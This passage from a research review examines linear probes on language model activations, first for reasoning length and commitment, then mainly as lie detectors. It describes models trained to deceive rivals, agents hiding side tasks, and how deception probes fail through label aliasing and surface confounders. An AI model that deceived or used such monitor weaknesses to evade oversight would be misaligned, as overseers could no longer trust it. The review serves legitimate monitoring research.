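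The experiment also lacked a control that adds a random direction of the same size. It shows that pushing along the probe's direction can change length, but other directions might too. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), a direction that contrasts fast with slow thinking also makes reasoning shorter or longer. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) steered along a direction for progress through the reasoning, and the model sometimes reached the same correct answer with up to six times fewer tokens.

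Some researchers interpret such results as planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* that activations at the prompt encode the length of the response and the number of reasoning steps. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* claims that models plan the number of reasoning tokens before they start and that the magnitude of one direction controls this number. However, Xu and colleagues (2026), using their own probes, found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models plan precisely only a short way ahead.

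Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan". Harder questions generally get longer solutions, so a probe can predict length from a model's representation of difficulty, even if the model doesn't represent length itself. To show that the model uses an estimate of length, researchers would have to remove or replace the natural activity along the probe's direction and see whether the solution's length changes.

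### Progress through a reasoning trace

A user waiting for an answer may prefer a progress bar to a token count. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, labelled each token of a reasoning trace by which tenth of the trace it fell in. They trained linear probes on traces from three small reasoning models solving mathematics problems. The best probe for each model predicted the right tenth 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On traces longer than any in training, the best accuracies fell to between 14% and 25%.

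The label depends only on the position $t$ and the total length $T$, so a monitor can score well by recovering $t$ and dividing it by a typical $T$. On unusually long traces, this shortcut would predict that the model was nearly done long before it was. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their probes may partly reflect position and expected length.

On benchmark problems with DeepScaleR-1.5B traces of ordinary length, the best probe was off by 15.7 percentage points on average. A baseline that uses only position, dividing it by the average trace length for that set of problems, was off by 18.5. Always answering 50% would be off by about 25 if the test points are spread evenly, so position alone is enough to get most of the probe's improvement over that constant guess.

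They also fine-tuned the models to write progress reports into their own reasoning. The reports in the training data came at fairly regular intervals, so a model could learn to extrapolate from its earlier ones. To discourage this, they trained some versions with up to half of the earlier reports hidden. For Qwen3-4B, hiding reports reduced the average error on mathematics from 23 to 16 points. The two smaller models had errors of 28 to 30 points with or without hiding, which is probably worse than always reporting 50%.

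Randomness in the continuations explains little of this. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues generated eight continuations from the same point, the progress values differed from their average by only 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 points for the least consistent model.

In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a different trace of progress, a path in the activations that makes one full turn over a chain of reasoning. They found it with principal component analysis, which can produce wave-like patterns from any data that drift gradually, so the path may also partly reflect position.

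### When the answer is settled

Neither the number of tokens left nor the model's progress shows whether its answer can still change. Predicting that requires a different label, which researchers can get from the model's behaviour in two ways.

One option is to train the monitor on the answer that the model eventually gives. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict this answer from the last token of the prompt, before Llama-3.1-8B had written any reasoning. They set a confidence threshold for each probe so that at least 90% of the predictions above it matched the model's eventual answer on validation data. When a probe's confidence was above its threshold, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise the model continued as usual.

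Across 27 text classification datasets, this cut the compute needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. Accuracy rose on some datasets, which would be odd if the probe only predicted what the model was going to write. The probe may have learned to do the task itself, because on tasks such as sentiment classification the model's eventual answer is usually right, so labels taken from its answers are nearly the same as the correct labels. A useful baseline for the savings would be to have the model answer directly, without reasoning.

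Two of the method's limits fit this explanation. The probes were less reliable on inputs that led to longer outputs. They also failed to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the knowledge needed to tell.

The other way to label commitment is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the model's reasoning. They labelled each point by whether the model had no confident answer, a confident answer that it later changed, or its final answer. In most traces, a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence, and they call this point the commitment boundary. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma model, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

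The text after the boundary often contains words of doubt and rechecking, which can mislead a monitor that treats such words as evidence of work. Scalena and colleagues tested how much this text matters by changing some of its numbers. When they changed 20% of the numbers, gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they made the changes before the boundary. When they changed half, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text therefore matters much less, but errors in it can still change the answer.

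Finding the boundary by interruption requires forcing the model to answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained small probes to recognise the boundary from activations. They trained the probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on three other datasets as well. Stopping when the probe detected the final answer cut reasoning tokens by a median of 6% to 55%, depending on the model and dataset. The probe stopped the model too early in up to 21% of traces.

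The baseline cut every trace at a fixed percentage of its length. It serves the same purpose for predicting commitment as the countdown does for predicting tokens left. The probe gave higher accuracy for the same saving on all four datasets. This comparison is fairly demanding because the baseline uses each trace's total length, which a live system doesn't know.

However, Scalena and colleagues took labels only from traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. A monitor in use would also run on traces in which the model settles on a wrong answer. The definition of commitment doesn't involve correctness, so stopping those traces at the boundary would just produce the error sooner. Forcing an answer is also an intervention, and it may make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept considering alternatives.

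Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, interrupted reasoning in a similar way but scored the answers against an answer key. They sampled 16 answers at each stopping point and looked for the earliest point with the highest accuracy. Across six models and four groups of tasks, an average of 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9 percentage points lower at the end of the reasoning. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

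Traces with more surplus text did not generally lose more accuracy. On the MATH problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while on graduate-level science questions 61.4% came after it and accuracy fell by 17 points. Two attempts by the same model at the same question differed in surplus by 20 percentage points on average. A monitor that reads only the prompt can't distinguish between those attempts.

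## A truth probe fitted only where the model tells the truth

Ashok and May trained probes on a model's eventual answers. Because those answers were mostly right, the probes may have learned to do the task rather than predict what the model would answer. This ambiguity is worse for a probe meant to catch lies, because behaviour and truth differ when a model lies. Jayabahu studied the problem in a game where truth and behaviour have separate labels.

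In each trial, a prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In one pair of trials, the prompt says that an access flag is set to 1. In the first, the user claims to be an ally, asks for the flag's value and gives a code for the reply, L for 0 and K for 1. The second is identical except that the word "rival" replaces "ally". Every trial has four labels.

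| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: what the game asks the model to report | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter: the code letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer: the model's letter, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The game draws a new pair of letters for every trial, so the output letter varies independently of the answer it stands for. Otherwise, a probe could succeed just by reading which letter the model was about to write.

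### Perfect aliasing

Suppose a developer wants a truth probe and has only ally trials to train it on. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. On every ally trial, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained to predict the truth and a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would therefore get the same examples and labels, and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on held-out ally trials can't reveal the problem, because the two labels agree there too.

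On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Let $s$ be the probe's score, and pick at random one rival trial $x_1$ whose secret bit is 1 and another, $x_0$, whose secret bit is 0. As a truth detector, the probe should score $x_1$ higher:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s(x_1) > s(x_0)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(x_1) = s(x_0))$$

The prescribed answer is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_0$. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe should therefore score $x_0$ higher:

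$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P(s(x_0) > s(x_1)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(x_1) = s(x_0))$$

Either $x_1$ scores higher, or $x_0$ does, or they tie. The probabilities of these three cases add up to 1, and the two halves for ties make one whole, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

This follows from the labels alone, for any network or layer. A truth probe that scores 0.1 on rival trials is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.9. Jayabahu confirmed the sum for 751 combinations of trained model and layer, but this only checks that the code works.

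The identity doesn't say which of the two scores will be the high one. An earlier study of true and false statements helps to explain what decides it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, investigated why probes trained on affirmative statements ("The city of Bhopal is in India") fail on negated ones. They approximated the activations for a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

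where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction $t_P$ does so in affirmative statements and points the other way in negated ones. Used alone as a detector, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

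If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the formula becomes $\mu + \tau(t_G + t_P)$. The data then contain only the sum of the two directions. Suppose that a probe uses this sum as its weights and that the two directions are at right angles. The average gap between its scores for true and false statements is then

$$2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

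On negated statements, the second term is subtracted. The probe still works on them if $t_G$ is the stronger component, fails if the two are equally strong, and ranks false statements above true ones if $t_P$ is stronger.

The formula also applies to the game if $\tau$ is the secret bit and $p$ is the role, +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The product $\tau p$ is then the prescribed answer. In this simplified picture, a probe fitted on ally trials ranks rival trials backwards in any layer where the activations represent the coming answer more strongly than the secret bit.

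### Training on both kinds of trial

To separate the labels, Jayabahu trained a second probe on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label. In an even mixture, the prescribed answer matches the truth half the time, so it does not help predict the truth.

Some of the models learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Others had a prompt instructing them to deceive rivals. The table gives each probe's AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials, at the model's last layer.

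| Model | Why it deceives | Rivals answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (average of three runs) | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, smaller training steps and batches | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
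| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The ally-fitted probe's score of 0.006 means that it ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse. If the bit had gone from the activations, the score should be near 0.5. A developer who had only this probe might misread the score as a sign that training had taught Gemma to hide the truth or to stop representing it.

However, the reversed ranking is only weak evidence that the model keeps a record of the truth separate from its answer. This Gemma always lies to rivals, so a probe that detects its upcoming answer can rank the bits in exactly the reverse order without any such record. The mixed probe is better evidence, because a linear probe that used only the prescribed answer and the role could not fit the mixed probe's training labels. It would have to weight the answer positively for allies and negatively for rivals, but a linear probe has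 only one weight for the answer.

This argument has a gap because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials. In principle, a mixed probe could have scored 1.000 on rivals by reading the answer in reverse, and failed on allies. The weights make this unlikely. In the four reward-trained models compared, the cosine between the mixed and ally-fitted directions at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas a simple reversal would give −1.

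The scores at different depths fit the two-component picture. In the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through layer 42, the last. The ally-fitted probe also worked well up to layer 16, then deteriorated, and in one run it scored 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. This would happen if the bit were available throughout and the model computed its answer halfway through the layers.

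### Models that give rivals a constant answer

The last two models in the table, whose ally-fitted probes did not invert, gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. The Llama model told rivals the truth on every trial where the bit was 1 and on none where it was 0, so it always answered "1". The Mistral model always answered "0". Their deception rates are near 50% only because the secret bit is 0 on about half the trials.

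The reward may explain how they got stuck. A true answer earned 1 when given to an ally and −2 when given to a rival, while a false one earned −1 and 1.5 respectively. With equal numbers of each role and each bit, complete honesty earns an average of −0.5 per trial. Telling allies the truth and giving rivals a constant answer earns 0.375, and telling allies the truth and rivals a falsehood earns 1.25. A model may settle on the constant answer because it is a large improvement on honesty.

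The two scores still add up to 1 in these models, because the game's rules define the prescribed answer whatever the model does. In the Llama model, the ally-fitted probe scores 0.815 for truth and therefore 0.185 for the prescribed answer. So aliasing does not force a truth probe to invert. In the two-component picture, a constant answer adds the same amount to every rival trial's score, so only the component for the bit affects the ranking. That would explain why these probes still worked, although Jayabahu did not test this.

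These models also show that a deception rate can mislead. The code changes on every trial, so the letter can vary even when the answer it stands for stays the same. Checking whether the model always wrote the same letter would not have caught the constant answers. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the deception rate separately for each value of the true bit.

Inversion doesn't depend on reward training either. In a simpler version of the game without code letters, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. But the instructed Llama lied to rivals on only 73.5% of trials, so the gap may not come from the difference between learning to deceive and following orders. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals. The probe scored 0.000 on both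 members of every pair.

### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or stage of training they compare, so a change in the score can come from the activations or from the probe. To separate the two, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, on 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu scored each wording twice, once with a probe refitted to that wording's ally trials and once with a probe fitted on a single wording and then frozen.

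Across the other 14 wordings, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. The frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 and never inverted. The gap was widest on one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes read the same activations, and both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

This can happen because many sets of weights separate the ally trials perfectly. Each refitted probe had about 350 training examples and thousands of activation values to weight, and nothing in the ally labels favours weights that also work on rivals. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar scores either, since two of the wordings made the model lie to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

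The same sensitivity appears in probes for more realistic deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a prompt had asked for honesty or dishonesty, and tested them all on the same data. The choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their scores, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with a standard pair of prompts scored 0.374, while one trained with a pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the second pair after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic, but 0.374 clearly wasn't a fixed property of the model. Jayabahu cites the 0.374 as a below-chance score that readers could misinterpret, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused it.

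A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu also took a mixed probe from the original game and applied it to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma it scored as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted to the new version reached 1.000. The frozen score measures whether the old direction still works, and the refitted score measures whether any linear direction does. Reporting both keeps readers from confusing the two.

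### A copy of the prompt

The game's most serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed probe may only be reading a copy of that bit in the activations. A monitor for a deployed model would usually need to detect facts that the model has inferred or remembered.

In the version where the model works out the bit, a prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the numbers, so the bit can't be determined from the rule alone or from which queue is larger. When Gemma was instructed to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. Separate probes could already identify the larger queue and the rule perfectly at layers 8 and 16. The model therefore seems to combine the two facts after layer 16, and the probe isn't just picking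 up a digit from the prompt. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

This version doesn't reproduce the main result. The instructed Gemma lied to rivals on only 54.5% of trials and gave allies the right answer on 73.3%. Three attempts to train a model by reward to deceive about an inferred bit failed. Nobody has yet shown an ally-fitted probe scoring near zero on a model that must infer the bit and always lies about it to rivals.

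The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted one (700 versus roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. The extra examples alone probably don't explain the jump from 0.006 to 1.000, since another 350 ally trials would have left the two labels identical. All the answers were single letters, and the approach might work less well on lies spread over several paragraphs.

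### Decoding and use

As with the length probes, a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The game also provides no way to tell a belief about the bit from a leftover copy of it. Jayabahu tested whether the model uses this information by adding each probe's direction to the activations while the model answered rivals. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was larger than the typical activation vector.

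The instructed Gemma was easier to influence. On rival trials where the bit was 1, pushing along the mixed direction produced between 37% and 52% truthful answers, depending on the strength and sign of the push. Pushing along the ally-fitted direction produced between 16% and 93%. So the direction that is worse at reading the truth had more influence on the answer, as one would expect if it partly represents the answer. But applying the same push on every trial may just make the answer "1" more likely, so the experiment can't show what either direction represents in the model.

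Jayabahu also tried removing the direction, and the model's behaviour didn't change. But the removal had failed, because a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what was left, so the test couldn't show whether the model uses the bit.

### Where the truth labels come from

A truth probe's training data must include cases in which truth and behaviour differ. Labels computed from behaviour can't identify those cases, so the truth labels have to come from somewhere else. In the game, they come from the program that draws the secret bit.

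Including some such cases may not be enough if the two labels still mostly agree. Lu (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Four language models answered each question eight times. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer per question, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept the pairs where it was confident in both judgements. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

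One of the probes in the study used the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Its labels came from an answer key, and its training data included the conflicting cases. When trained on one subject and tested on the other, it ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight comparisons. The likely reason is that models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones, so the difference between the averages still contains some of the model's own judgement. An even mixture of allies and rivals removes this imbalance. (The test deliberately concentrates on conflicts, so it doesn't show how often such a probe would fail in ordinary use.)

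Probing an earlier layer may help when no labelled lies are available. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For example, the sum treated as correct for Bob is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They trained probes only on Alice's questions and recognised that a probe could learn either the right answer or whatever the model was going to output.

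On Bob's questions, probes in the middle layers usually followed the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer, which a developer can find from truthful examples alone. At that layer, their best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

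The ally-fitted probes in Jayabahu's game also read the bit correctly in the middle layers, but the range of layers where they do so can be narrow. In the Llama model that always deceived rivals, the probe scored 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32. Without labelled lies, a developer can't check whether the probe works at the chosen layer, and there are none from a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Researchers often create labelled lies by instructing a model to lie.

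## Lie detectors trained on instructed lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to be honest or dishonest and followed the instruction with a factual statement. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at each token of the statement except the last five, with the instruction as the label.

The statements were true scientific facts in both cases, so this training set contained no false statements. The label recorded only the instruction, so any trace of the instruction in the activations was enough for a perfect training score, and such traces are easy to find. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, and its score on held-out training data was already at its maximum at layer 4. They had to use a separate set of deceptive role-play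 to choose a layer, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done.

The probe nevertheless worked in more realistic settings. In one, the model played a stock trader who acted on inside information and then hid this from a manager without being told to. Across the test sets, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

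The probe also worked on the insider trading, so it had learned something broader than the wording of the instruction. It may still respond to deception as a topic, whether or not anyone is deceiving, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge. Their false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because they measured it on ordinary chats that had nothing to do with deception.

### Labels from instructions, judges and datasets

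*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured how well probes transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a scenario and a fact, and then a user asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive, and this instruction was the label. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and a second language model judged from the answer whether Llama had deceived.

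| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, while the probe trained on instructed deception did noticeably worse on spontaneous deception. The instructed probe's score of 0.918 is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried. The gap widened when the probes had to distinguish fabrication from omission. The instructed probe identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, whereas the spontaneous probe identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

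The judge's labels were the noisier of the two kinds. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. Luikham suggests that the noise may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting, or that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also easily detects more obvious ones.

I think a simpler explanation is that the spontaneous probe could learn little from the prompt. Honest and deceptive answers in that set both followed scenarios with a reason to deceive, and a probe at the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of only 0.604. The spontaneous probe therefore had to use the answer to do well, while the instructed probe could use the instruction.

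Instructed examples did have an advantage when Luikham steered the model with directions derived from each kind of deception. Steering against the instructed direction made 97% of previously fabricated answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random ones. There were few fabricated answers, but the comparison with random directions makes it fairly clear that the instructed examples capture something the model uses when it deceives without instructions.

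Labels can also come from text that the model never wrote. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with labels on the model's own output. Its probes predicted whether a reasoning model's reply would be harmful rather than whether the model was lying, but the comparison is useful because it used the same test for both kinds of label.

To train the fixed-text probe, they inserted conversations from a public dataset into a template and kept the dataset's labels. For the other probe, they let each model reason and reply, had a classifier label the reply, and trained on the activations from the prompt and the reasoning. They then tested both probes on new prompts, using the model's actual replies to decide what counted as harmful.

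Chrabąszcz and colleagues prefer to combine tokens by keeping the highest value of each feature. With this method, detectors trained on labels for the model's own output did better than those trained on fixed-text labels for all seven models, with an average AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.921. They call this near-parity. That describes the five Qwen and Llama models, where the gaps were 0.002 to 0.026, but the gaps for the two Gemma models were 0.101 and 0.117. Averaging over tokens instead reduced the overall difference to about 0.02 and put the fixed-text detectors ahead for one Gemma model.

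Probes trained on labels of the model's own output therefore generalised better, but the test favoured them. It used the same kind of reasoning trace as their training data, and the same classifier labelled both, so a probe could score higher by learning the classifier's mistakes. The comparison also covers only one test set.

Fixed text poses an extra problem for lie detection because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Bomb-making instructions, by contrast, are harmful whoever wrote them. A dataset can supply the label for every model only if it is limited to facts that any competent model would know.

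### Honest text that looks deceptive

In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for false alarms. One was the instructed probe, and the other was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. Every example in the new test sets was honest but had surface features associated with deception. Gupta and colleagues warn that probes may react to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play or negative sentiment, and present the test as showing that apparent success at detecting deception often comes from surface features.

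A test with only honest examples gives a false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold, but no AUROC. A probe might give high scores to everything a villain says and still score the villain's lies above the honest remarks. Checking this requires comparing true and false statements in the same setting.

Von Klinski and colleagues made that comparison for eight earlier probes. They wrote prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three language models answered about 100 factual questions per character, once in character and once as the usual assistant, which produced 8,916 answers.

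Whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. They checked for consistency by asking each question five times. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is in character. By this standard, a probe that follows the character's beliefs has failed, although someone who wanted to detect only an intention to deceive might disagree.

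In the original data, all false answers follow a character prompt and all true ones follow the assistant prompt. A probe can therefore do well just by telling the prompts apart. To remove this shortcut, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both true and false answers after the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, including those from two further tests explained below.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
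|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| The same facts with nearly the same instructions, fitted differently | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after an instructed lie or honest answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
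| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts in a chat, plus answers given under an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the instructed probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in the top row, fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers followed the same prompt. The score of the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fell even further. In both training sets, an instruction separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe on truthful and false answers to the same prompt, so the prompt alone could not predict the label. That probe's score barely changed.

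Instruction labels don't always lead to such a collapse. The probe in the second row, from *Representation Engineering* by Zou and colleagues (2023), uses almost the same training data as the one above it, with "untruthful" instead of "dishonest" in the instructions. It was fitted with principal component analysis instead of logistic regression. It scored 0.824 with the shared prompt, so the way a probe is fitted also matters.

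### Likelihood and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were detecting properties that usually accompany truth, so they built tests in which those properties accompany falsehood instead. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples of wrong answers earning points, which makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer. In the persona belief test, a character privately believes something false but has no instruction to say it.

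One question in the compliance test asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the formatting instruction. Seven of the eight earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked the answers backwards on the original character data (0.196) and on the persona-belief test (0.000).

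Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat dishonesty as a violation of their training, so dishonesty and violations may share a direction in the activations. Another possible explanation for the instructed probe is that it learned to detect disobedience. In its training data, a true statement after "be honest" obeys the instruction, and the same statement after "be dishonest" disobeys it. The label "deceptive" therefore coincides with disobedience, a case of the aliasing described in the previous section. A probe that detects disobedience would flag "(13)". It would also flag a true answer from a model that is supposed to be playing a flat-earther, which fits the drop to 0.438.

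The last row of the table shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. To break the link with obedience, they added questions to its training data for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, paired each with both a right and a wrong answer, and labelled the answers by correctness. They note that the probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data around these confounders. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, although that test also resembles the added examples in making the false answer the expected one.

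On two Gemma models, the new probe scored at least 0.900 with separate prompts and with the shared prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests on Gemma 4 but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt. Other confounders must therefore exist, and the new probe could be vulnerable to some that nobody has tested yet.

### Training on contradictions

The strongest results so far come from a larger and more varied training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. In half of the transcripts, the assistant's final reply contains a falsehood, meaning it contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. The label doesn't depend on whether anyone told the model to lie, and researchers can reuse the transcripts with other models. Hollinsworth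 and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer may be honest or deceptive, and the reply to the follow-up may be yes or no. "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, and "No" is the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe can't predict the label from the earlier answer alone or from the word "Yes" or "No" alone.

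To use a probe on a new conversation $C$, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a follow-up question and usually compare the probe's scores for the two possible replies:

$$\Delta(C) = m(C, \text{Yes}) - m(C, \text{No})$$

Any part of the score that depends only on the conversation cancels out, as it did in the comparison of two answers to the same question. A villainous character or an alarming topic can't raise $\Delta$ just by raising both scores.

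The main test gave AI agents a hidden side task to carry out during their assigned work, and the probes had to flag the steps that served the side task. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe flagged more of these steps at a 1% false-alarm rate than text monitors, which were language models that read the agent's visible actions. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than the text monitor Kimi K3. The best AUROCs were much closer, at 0.987 for probes and 0.977 for text monitors on one set of tasks, and 0.980 and 0.976 on the other.

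The agents were following instructions, so this does not test spontaneous deception. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, so they lacked information about its instructions that its activations could carry. Detecting the secret instructions would not have been enough, though, because steps before the side task began counted as innocent. The probes also beat the agent's own probabilities for admitting or denying misconduct, which were based on the same instructions.

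Hollinsworth and colleagues set every detector's threshold on the test data, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold in use, and they say false alarms could be a problem in real deployments. Performance was still rising when they used all 152,980 examples. Their four probe designs ranged from averages of simple linear probes to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. The designs performed similarly on most of the larger agents, but on Kimi K3 the two that combined information across tokens reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes.

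Much of this training data is artificial, and nearly all of it was written by models other than the ones being probed. The results therefore also support the use of fixed text, at least when the labels don't depend on a particular model's beliefs. Running these probes on von Klinski and colleagues' character and compliance tests, which many earlier probes failed, would be useful.

### What an elicited belief can show

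Some lies contradict the conversation, and a reader can spot these without knowing anything about the model. Other lies look exactly like honest statements, so for one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled answers by comparing them with a belief they had elicited beforehand. They did not use such labels for training.

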